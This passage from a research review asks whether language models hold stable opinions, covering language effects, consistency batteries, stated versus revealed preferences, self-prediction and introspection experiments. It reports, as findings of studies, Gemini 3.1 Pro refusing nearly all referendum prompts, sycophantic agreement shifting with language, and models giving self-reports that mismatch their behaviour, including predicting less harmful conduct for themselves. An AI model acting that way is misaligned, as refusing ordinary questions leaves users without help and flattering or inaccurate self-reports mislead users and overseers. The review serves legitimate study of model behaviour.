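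The model could instead have one view that it expresses differently in each language because each makes different text likely. Debevc and colleagues favour an account of this kind. They told models to answer as characters from each corner of the Political Compass, and the characters usually kept their relative positions from one language to the next. This suggests that the models use one political map in all 14 languages, with each language shifting positions slightly. But a model could use the same map in every language and still hold different views in each, just as two people can agree on what counts as left-wing and disagree about politics. Asked about the Aegean islands, a model might draw on different arguments in Greek and in Turkish, as people do in Zaller's account when the wording of a question changes.

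Language may also be a clue to who is asking. Most people who write in Turkish are Turkish, so a model might side with Turkey for the same reason it gives conservative answers to a conservative. Researchers can test this by stating the user's country. If language matters only as a clue to nationality, a user who says they are from Turkey should get the same answer in English and in Turkish. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) made this comparison for individualist and collectivist values. With the country stated, answers in the local language were still less individualist on average than answers in English, so nationality did not fully explain the difference. Language also shifted Claude's and Gemini's answers in opposite directions.

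A model that recognises such a clue may not act on it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested models on conversations that hinted at the user's country through details such as a French shop or the format of a phone number. The models could infer the user's background but failed to adapt their answers to it.

Finally, a change of language can make a model more agreeable, or less neutral, without changing its view of the issue. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) told three older models that a friend held an opinion and asked for the model's own stance. The 353 opinions were about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism, with some in favor and some against. In English, GPT-4o mini agreed with 63 of them and disagreed with 39. In Arabic, it agreed with 160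 and disagreed with none. If its views had been different in Arabic, it should have agreed more with one side and disagreed more with the other.

Claude 3.5 Haiku changed differently, staying neutral on 328 of the opinions in English but only 184 in Arabic, where it both agreed and disagreed more often. Aldahlawi and colleagues think that training against sycophancy may work better in English and other languages with plenty of training text. If they had given GPT-4o mini only one side's opinions, its extra agreement in Arabic would have looked like a change of view.

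## Consistency batteries and what agreement between answers proves

Most of the experiments so far changed one feature of a question at a time, such as a loaded term, the asker or the language. A consistency battery varies several features and measures how much the answers agree. High agreement can come from a stable stance, as researchers often infer, or from causes that have little to do with the question.

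### Building and scoring a battery

A battery can include related questions on the same topic as well as paraphrases, translations and changes of format. For example, it might include the questions of whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal, since someone who finds it acceptable will usually want it to be legal. Researchers also run identical prompts repeatedly to see how much the answers vary by chance.

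Repeating a prompt cannot replace rewording it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the two on factual questions. On one test, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 17.2% when it was reworded.

Invented scores illustrate what a battery can reveal. The scale runs from −2 (strongly opposed) to +2 (strongly in favour). A question's variance is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean.

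| Question | Plain wording | Paraphrase | Multiple choice | Translation | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| B | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On question A, the model is in favour or neutral in every version. On question B, it takes a side in every version, but the answers for and against cancel out in the average. On question C, it is neutral. B and C have the same mean, so reporting only the averages would make the model look neutral on both.

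The choice of measure affects how consistent a model looks. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues report both the range of scores across repeated runs and how often the answers cross the neutral midpoint. In the table, A's answers span 2 points and B's span 4, and only B's cross the midpoint. Correlation is a more lenient measure. If a model scores three questions +2, +1 and 0 in one wording and +1, 0 and −1 in another, the correlation is 1 even though every answer fell by a point. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 to 0.97 between answers to the official and reworded versions of the Political Compass, yet the rewording changed some models' overall scores substantially.

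### Splitting the variance

The twelve scores in the table have a total variance of 1.22, which splits into two parts:

**total variance (1.22) = variance between question means (0.22) + average variance within questions (1.00)**

Only 18% of the variation therefore reflects which question the model is answering. The rest, 1.00, is variation between versions of the same question. Of this, 0.44 comes from a shift common to all three questions, since the plain and multiple-choice versions average +1 while the paraphrases and translations average −0.33. The other 0.56 comes from changes that affect some questions more than others, such as the paraphrase that reversed the answer to B but didn't change the answers to A and C. A researcher can correct for a common shift, but no single correction would fix the answers to B.

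Noise adds a third part to the variance. Suppose each score in the table is an average over many runs, and single answers vary around it with a variance of 0.30. The total variance of single answers is then 1.52, with 0.22 from the question, 1.00 from the context and 0.30 from noise. A researcher who runs each prompt only once cannot separate context from noise, and will overestimate the effect of context. *Brittlebench* (2026), which splits the variance of right and wrong answers in a similar way, treats its figure for prompt effects as an upper bound.

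Averaging over more questions, prompts and runs reduces these random variations. As Messing points out, averaging doesn't reduce the influence of choices that stay the same, such as the temperature or the scoring method. Researchers have to vary those choices too, or report how much the result depends on them.

Debevc and colleagues applied this approach to the Political Compass. Their 300 combinations of language, instructions and format also varied the order of the options and the letters or numbers that labelled them. They gave the test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and read the probability of each option directly. For each model, they split the variance of its position on an axis, *C*, across prompt configurations, *s*:

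Var(*C*) = average over *s* of Var(*C* | *s*) + variance over *s* of E(*C* | *s*)

The first term measures how undecided the model is under a given prompt, and the second measures how much its expected position varies between prompts. Lowering the temperature reduced indecision but increased sensitivity to the prompt, and in the larger models the total stayed roughly constant.

A consistency battery run at temperature zero can make a nearly undecided model look certain of its answer to each prompt but inconsistent across prompts. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the total variance is 0.25, and the wording accounts for only 1% of it. At temperature zero, the model always agrees under the first wording and never under the second. The total variance is still 0.25, but the wording now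 accounts for all of it.

The same study found a real case like question B. Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre of the compass, although it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79% of economic items. Its answers pointed left and right equally often, as random answers would, so its score wasn't evidence that it was moderate. In the much larger Gemma 3 27B, 71% of economic answers pointed left. When told to answer as a centrist, that model mostly softened its answers without changing sides. The share of strong answers fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left.

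### Why two studies disagreed about consistency

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, expected models to be inconsistent but found that large ones were fairly consistent. They used GPT-4 to write questions about 180 controversial and uncontroversial topics from the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Paraphrases and translations brought the battery to about 8,000 questions. They scored changes in the probabilities that a model gave to supporting and opposing answers, from 0 for no change to about 0.46 for a complete reversal. Across related questions on American topics, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and human participants averaged 0.29. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

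The comparison with people favors the models. Someone who is torn 60–40 might answer yes to one question and no to the next, which the measure treats as a complete reversal, while a model that gives probabilities of 60% and 40% both times counts as perfectly consistent. This may also help explain why models without chat training scored as more consistent than their chat versions, since a model can score well by repeating the same probabilities even if they don't strongly favor either answer.

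Chat models were less consistent on controversial topics, but the wording of the battery's questions may have widened the gap. "Yes" expressed support in 91% to 98% of the questions on uncontroversial topics, compared with about 65% in most of the controversial sets. A model that always said yes would therefore look more consistent on an uncontroversial topic like national parks than on euthanasia. A yes-saying habit cannot explain the whole gap, because models also varied more across paraphrases of a single question when the topic was controversial, and "yes" should mean the same thing in each paraphrase. Some inconsistency between related questions is also reasonable, since, as Moore and colleagues note, a person can oppose euthanasia morally but not legally.

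In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They put 180 international survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the presentation. Some versions reversed the order of the answer options, and others asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often had a larger effect than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposing cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating changed which values the models seemed to prefer.

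The two sets of results are compatible because the studies used different measures. Adjacent options on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so the difference between countries is about a third of a step. A shift of that size could change which country a model most resembles without moving many of its answers from support to opposition. Changing how questions are presented can therefore invalidate a claim that a model "has Japanese values" without invalidating a claim that it supports women's rights.

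### A battery that discards conflicting answers

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, used politicians' social media posts instead of questionnaire items. Their battery, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians from governing and opposition blocs in 23 countries, all in English or translated into it. Each model saw each post in seven separate prompts. Five were multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model agreed with the post or supported it. The other two had the model write a reply or a comment to go with the post, and a judge model classified the text.

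A post counts toward a model's results only if at least four of the five multiple-choice answers match and none takes the opposite side. The researchers then compare that stance with the stances in the reply and the comment. They discard the post if the three stances include both support and opposition, or if no two of them match.

When Osman and colleagues examined 2,000 cases from Gemma 3 12B, the multiple-choice answers disagreed too much to pass in 27% of them. The multiple-choice, reply and comment stances all matched in only 714 of the 2,000 cases (36%). Newer models also had trouble answering consistently. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 of 100 posts from Russia's governing bloc, consistently opposed 17, and took no consistent side on the other 79.

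These failures do not show that the models had no stance. Two annotators examined the 90 answers in 30 disagreements. They found 22 hedged or weak expressions of a stance, ten answers that missed the post's main point, nine that cited a lack of context and five refusals. The judge had mislabelled three. A short post about an unfamiliar dispute may be hard to assess, so a model's answers can vary because the question is unclear, even if its opinion is stable.

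Neutrality training can lower consistency scores too. Gemma 3 12B's multiple-choice answers agreed 60.8% of the time before chat training and 49.5% afterwards, while the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1%. When the researchers excluded neutral and unsure answers, agreement barely changed, from 67.8% to 68.2%. The chat model more often stayed neutral in one version of a prompt and took a side in another, but it was no more likely to contradict itself.

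### Coherence between different choices

A model can give the same stock answer to every paraphrase of a question, because the paraphrases all ask the same thing. Choosing consistently between many different outcomes is harder. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a national carbon tax, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They made 23 models choose which of two outcomes they would prefer, usually asking ten times per prompt and always presenting each pair in both orders.

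They then looked for a single ranking that could explain the choices. Their model gives each outcome a utility, or degree of desirability, that varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer adjusts the means and variances to fit some of the choices, and the researchers check whether the result predicts choices it was not fitted to.

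More capable models made choices that were easier to predict and less often contradictory. A model contradicts itself if it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Three random choices would form such a cycle 25% of the time, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of unseen choices. Of its four subjects, accuracy was lowest for choices between policies, at 92.1%.

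Models contradict themselves less often when the outcomes being compared are far apart. Almost any model will prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, and a cycle of preferences usually requires at least one close comparison. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to choose option "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose, because treating such pairs as 50–50 improved their predictions. But the same improvement would appear if a model had no opinion about the two outcomes and defaulted to one letter, so it isn't evidence that the model values them equally.

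Their most widely discussed finding was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a neutral option, and it chose neutral every time. On a scale without that option, its answers again ranked the countries. Because a ranking appeared in both studies, it is probably not just noise. But it may not affect any answer where the model can decline to choose, and the neutral answer may itself be a product of training.

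Utility functions also fit models' choices better than their estimates of dollar amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. These were judgments about other people's preferences, so they do not directly contradict the results about a model's own choices.

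### Making an outcome better step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the earlier study and checked whether preferences carried over to improved versions of them. They turned each of 100 outcomes into a ladder of seven statements, from least to most desirable. The steps had to change the quality or magnitude of one feature, not the number of items, so a ladder could go from a poor generator to an excellent one but not from one generator to five.

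The researchers compared every statement on a ladder with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often seven successive versions beat one outside statement. A coherent model's curve should never fall, because each improved outcome should win at least as often as the version before it. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but a drop from 50% to 48% at the fifth step would make the whole curve fail.

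| Model | Chose the better of two statements on a ladder (%) | Curves that never fell (%) | Curves with a significant trend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2 | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4 | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0 | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8 | 25.3 | 86.1 |

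When shown two statements from the same ladder, the models nearly always recognised the better one. Yet on average across the 16 configurations, only 59.5% of curves never fell. Letting a GPT-5.4 model reason before answering improved its score, and this mattered more than the model's size. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the earlier study overstated how coherent models are.

The test is strict because a single fall in six steps is enough to fail. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that each step held about 92% of the time. But the test is also lenient, because a flat curve passes. A coherent model should produce flat curves when the outside statement is a catastrophe, but a model that ignored the improvements would produce them too. At least 22% of the Opus curves passed without a significant trend, so Opus's lead may partly reflect how often its curves were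 flat.

The differences between topics are also uncertain, because only three of the 100 ladders concerned personal freedom and only one concerned religion. Without reasoning, models averaged 38% on personal freedom, 40% on religion and 68% on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which would fit the inconsistency Moore and colleagues found on controversial topics.

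### Habits, scripts and selection

A habit of saying no can produce high agreement without any view of the question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Grok and Qwen each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of Swiss referendum questions. Qwen voted yes about half the time, while Grok did so on only 6% to 17% of questions, depending on the language. If each model had answered at random, with its own rate of yes votes in each language, Qwen's answers would have matched on 12% of the questions and Grok's on 61%. The same score is therefore much weaker evidence that Grok has a view. Grok might sincerely oppose most of the proposals, but testing that would require reversed versions, on which a model that opposed the originals should vote yes.

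Answering habits can even look like an ideology. Debevc and colleagues calculated that always choosing the first option on the Political Compass, "strongly disagree", gives a score of +4.36 toward the authoritarian end. Varying the option order identifies a model that always picks the first option, but not one that disagrees with everything. In WorldPOLL, the Israeli model DictaLM had the opposite habit and never consistently opposed any political bloc, even when two blocs were rivals.

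Trained scripts are harder to detect than habits because they can vary with the topic. If a model were trained to stay neutral on abortion, its answers would score like those to question C. Coherence across hundreds of outcomes makes a fixed script less likely, but a model could still have learned a conventional ranking from its training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause.

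Discarding inconsistent answers can also exaggerate a lean. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of supporting any given post and otherwise opposes it, and that its answers to the seven WorldPOLL prompts are independent. Only about 8% of posts would pass the filter, and the model would appear to support more than 99% of those. Readers need the share of discarded posts, which WorldPOLL reports, to see how much of the model's behaviour the remaining stances represent.

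Still, chance does not explain the stances that pass the filter, because a model that tossed a coin for each of the seven answers would pass on only 1.6% of posts. A general habit cannot explain them all either. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly opposed the posts from Russia's governing bloc on which it was consistent, but it consistently supported 42 of the Russian opposition's 100 posts and opposed only 2. Its answers therefore depended on what the posts said, though it would show the same pattern if it were repeating the prevailing opinion in English-language sources.

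## Whether stated views predict what the model does

A model can answer consistently because it holds a view or because it has learned a reply well. More questions of the same kind will not show which, but its behavior on other tasks might. Suppose a model says a wealth tax is a good idea however the question is worded. If it holds that view, and the view meets the criterion of use, the view should also affect its response when a user asks for ways to close a budget deficit or wants twenty policy proposals cut to five. If the stance appears only in survey answers, a learned reply is enough to explain everything we have observed.

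However, a failed prediction proves less than a successful one, because a model trained to stay neutral may have opinions that don't affect its work, just as a civil servant may.

### From a questionnaire to real referendums

The Swiss study *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, discussed earlier, mainly compared a questionnaire with real votes. Joel Barmettler compared how 66 models and 184 members of parliament answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters to candidates. The models answered yes, rather yes, rather no or no to each policy proposal. All 66 fell in a narrow cluster to the left of parliament's average. They mostly agreed more with the Social Democrats and the Greens than with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, as earlier questionnaire studies would suggest.

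Barmettler then had nine leading models vote in 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, each model read a summary from the official voters' booklet and answered only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these prompts in German, which left eight models to compare with the parties' official recommendations.

The eight models' agreement shifted from the left on the questionnaire to the centre on the referendums. They agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. The tilt toward the left weakened or reversed in every model, though Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most with the Green Liberals, a party between the left and the centre, on both tests.

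A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how far left it voted, either. The rank correlation was −0.25, but a moderate link could easily have gone undetected. With eight models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.55, and the models' questionnaire answers varied little.

The change of scale accounts for some of the drop in agreement. If a politician says "yes" and a model says "rather no", the questionnaire's formula counts them as 44% in agreement, because it squares the distance between the answers. In a yes/no vote, the same mild disagreement counts as 0% agreement. Barmettler warns against reading much into the size of the 37-point fall in agreement with the Social Democrats, but thinks the scale cannot explain the direction of the shift.

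Another difference between the tests might contribute to it. The questionnaire compares a model with each of a party's members, while the referendum test compares it with the party's recommendation. If members split 60–40 on a proposal, a model that sides with the majority agrees with only 60% of them but fully matches the recommendation. If Die Mitte's members are more divided than those of the left-wing parties, this alone would raise its relative score on the referendum test.

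The models may also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 92% of those in which the winning side got 55% or less. Barmettler argues that memory could not explain the move to the centre, but it could if the centre parties usually recommended the winning side. Models did not do significantly worse on referendums held after their release, but for some models there were only eight such referendums.

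Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large voted no on almost everything, with Mistral saying yes to eight proposals. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative answer, so its votes seem to reflect resistance to change, or a habit of saying no, more than an ideology. Mistral's votes depended on the language. It voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh prompts.

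The results suggest that a lean measured on general proposals may not carry over to specific bills. But voting in reply to a prompt is still answering a question, and Barmettler did not test what the models do when nobody asks them how to vote.

### Allowing neutral answers

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applied this distinction to language models by pairing 23 general questions with concrete scenarios. GPT-4.1 answered that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. When deciding for a self-driving car, it swerved into one pedestrian to spare five, but not into two to spare five.

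Some of their pairs of general questions and scenarios do not test a principle. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenarios, it chose the more attractive partner when playing a man called Peter and the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. This may reveal a stereotype about women, but a claim about how people choose does not commit the model to either choice.

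Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions but picked a side in concrete scenarios. Gu and colleagues left the model out of their comparison because it had stated too few preferences. Whether researchers find a gap between such a model's stated views and its choices depends on how they treat its neutral answers.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models across 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. Each model stated its preferences by comparing the values in pairs. It also chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, and the researchers inferred its revealed ranking of the values from those choices. They scored how well the two rankings matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation.

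The match between the models' stated preferences and their choices in the dilemmas varied widely when they had to choose every time. It improved when they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the stated comparisons but not in the dilemmas, rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could give such answers in both, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

This is because Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before ranking the values. In the stated comparisons, this removed pairs on which the model had little or no preference and kept those on which its priorities were clearest. In the dilemmas, it could remove nearly all the data. A model that stayed neutral in 98% of them would leave only 60 choices for ranking 16 values, and a ranking based on so few choices may not match any other ranking, whatever the model's priorities are.

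The improved match is therefore evidence that the priorities a model volunteers predict its choices when it has to choose, but not that they guide it when it is free to stay neutral. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely improved the match and made it worse in every Claude model, so reminding a model of its stated priorities is evidently not enough to make it act on them.

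### Advice, effort and money

Giving advice is closer to how chat models are normally used. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 requests for advice. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told the user to book it, while all ten human annotators preferred to wait. The study also had 25 models rate their agreement with the questionnaire statements, reworded to describe the advice a model gives.

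Every model rated its own impulsiveness below the midpoint of the scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios that divided the annotators. That comparison depends partly on how tempting the researchers made each impulsive option, and they instructed the models to commit to one action. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive than others. This result is more telling because all the models faced the same scenarios.

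People usually work harder for outcomes they care about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do too. As the previous section reported, their seven models had ranked policies, countries, religions and animal species consistently. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low. Judges who did not know which outcome each text was written for preferred the text for the highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided cases, about what chance would produce.

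The models could have done better work. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When it was a harmful cause, their work beat the version with no sponsor in only 40.5% of cases. So some outcomes affect how well a model writes, but the model's own ranking of outcomes does not predict which ones. A model might still prefer one policy and do equally good work whoever benefits, as many professionals try to. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations, where the task itself is to choose an outcome.

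Results from games are similar. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers and used those preferences to predict moves in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

### Questions about one specific behaviour

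Broad questions predict behaviour poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a standard personality test with questions about a particular task. A personality test item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a task question might be about how carefully the model intends to turn over cards in a game it is about to play. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

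The personality scores predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, which is within the range found in people. On implicit bias, however, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

A model that describes its intentions and then performs the task in the same conversation may follow them only because it can still read them. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The link between stated intentions and behaviour held for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy, because the sycophantic behaviour itself varied between conversations and the model had no stable tendency to report. A model's assurance that it would keep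 its position under pressure is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in another conversation.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 questionnaire items written for language models, on habits such as refusing too often or agreeing too readily. The models described themselves consistently, but only their self-reported wordiness matched their behaviour. The mismatch therefore does not seem to come mainly from using questionnaires written for humans.

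### Predicting their own behaviour

A model can describe itself accurately without self-knowledge. If most chatbots give way when a user insists, a model's statement that "I sometimes give way" will usually be right, even if the model only learned this from articles about chatbots. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) separated self-knowledge from general knowledge about chatbots by changing who the question was about.

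The researchers used nine existing tests of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Each test covered many situations, and they measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each. In the sycophancy test, for example, the situations were exam subjects, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. A prediction scored well if it identified the subjects in which the model did this more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, so its prediction didn't distinguish between subjects.

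The table gives the average correlation between several kinds of prediction and a model's measured behaviour.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
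| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The average of other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own self-description did, probably in part because averaging cancels out the errors of individual models. Comparing models one to one removes this advantage. In that comparison, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The gap should have been far wider if models had much private knowledge of themselves.

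On some tests, there was little for a model to know about itself that wasn't also true of other models. The same exam subjects are hard for different models, so almost none of the variation in their exam scores was specific to one model. But on the tests of following company policy, most of the variation was specific to the model, and models' predictions of their own behavior were still weak. Three frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better than smaller models at describing themselves.

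Models predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the situation. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This taught some of them to make narrow predictions, but it also changed how they behaved, so a model could accurately describe its behaviour before the training rather than after it.

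These results apply more directly to some questions about opinions than to others. How often a model gives way is a fact about thousands of conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network represents it. A stance on euthanasia could be different, since the model may compute it while answering. But "Would you tell a conservative the same thing?" is about behaviour across conversations, so a model's answer to it deserves little trust.

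### Ratings that disturb what they measure

Researchers also ask models to describe their current state, often with a number. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, checked such ratings against the activations of eight models. They trained linear probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They then generated 100 ten-turn conversations per model and, at each turn, asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was. They left the questions and ratings out of the continuing conversation so they could not affect later turns.

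The ratings were barely related to the probe's reading of the model's previous reply, which is the state a researcher would want to know about. Even where there was a clear positive link, that reading explained only 2% of the variation. A reading taken after the question, just before the model answered, explained 13.6%.

Martorell and Bianchi tested how asking for a rating affects the readings. They compared readings at the start of the model's next message after the user had either asked for a rating or continued the conversation. The readings typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much, so the shift does not depend on asking about feelings. The rating mostly reflects the model's state after it has begun to process the question.

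The later reading has a weakness as a measure of mood, because it comes from the same computation that produces the rating and may partly contain the number itself. Still, the ratings had some connection to what the probes measure. Steering a model along the probe's direction changed its rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the ratings were not very specific. A rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of the user.

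The study covered moods in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and its findings may not apply to opinions. But there is a similar risk that when a model rates its support for a policy from 1 to 5, the number reflects a state that did not exist before the question.

### Noticing an injected concept

The best evidence that models can report on their own states comes from experiments in which researchers put the state there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

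- **Accuracy**: the report is true.
- **Grounding**: the report depends on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
- **Internality**: the model does not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation**: the model registers that it is in the state, and does not just put the state into words.

A model's report that it leans left might be accurate but would not be grounded if it were based on studies of chatbots. A report inferred from the model's own earlier replies in the conversation would fail the test of internality.

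Lindsey used a method called concept injection. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", he asked a model about the word, recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

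Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected thought in about 20% of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect one. Injection also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push toward agreement. Some failed trials still showed the injection's effect. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

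Lindsey considers the first three conditions testable this way but has only indirect evidence for the fourth. Answering yes requires more than producing the word, so something in the model must detect that its state is unusual. The experiment does not identify the mechanism, and most of what the model adds about how the thought "feels" may be made up.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues studied how open-weight models detect a concept injected into their internal activity. They found that some internal features respond to the injection and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate, later processes. The ability to tell injected trials from ordinary ones was absent before chat training, appeared with preference training, and was most reliable when the model spoke as the Assistant.

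Training also seems to hide some of this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the part of Gemma 3 27B's activations that lies along a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that learning to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts. If so, the same training may lead models to deny having opinions.

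Critics have argued that a model might pass introspection tests merely by detecting that something is wrong, or by becoming more inclined to say yes. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made this harder. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three small models found the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, whereas guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. These figures cover only concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well.

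Zou and colleagues traced the models' answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. "Gate" heads affect whether the model reports any change, and "router" heads affect which position it names. When the researchers copied gate activity from a trial with the concept at one position and router activity from a trial with it at another, the models named the position from the router trial about 38% to 40% of the time and the position from the gate trial 3% to 5% of the time. The reports therefore depend on identifiable internal causes, which is strong evidence of grounding.

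None of this shows that models can report their opinions. An injected concept is out of place, and the model may be detecting that mismatch. An opinion from training would be part of the model's normal processing, so there would be nothing unusual to detect. Naming an injected concept such as "bread" is also much simpler than reporting whether one supports a wealth tax, how strongly, and whether the answer would change if someone else asked.

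In another, more relevant experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into its activations from before the reply, it was more likely to accept the word as intended. The model's account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but Lindsey could make that account false by altering that state. To test whether a model can report a stance in the same way, researchers would need to know the stance beforehand, change it, and see whether the report changes too.

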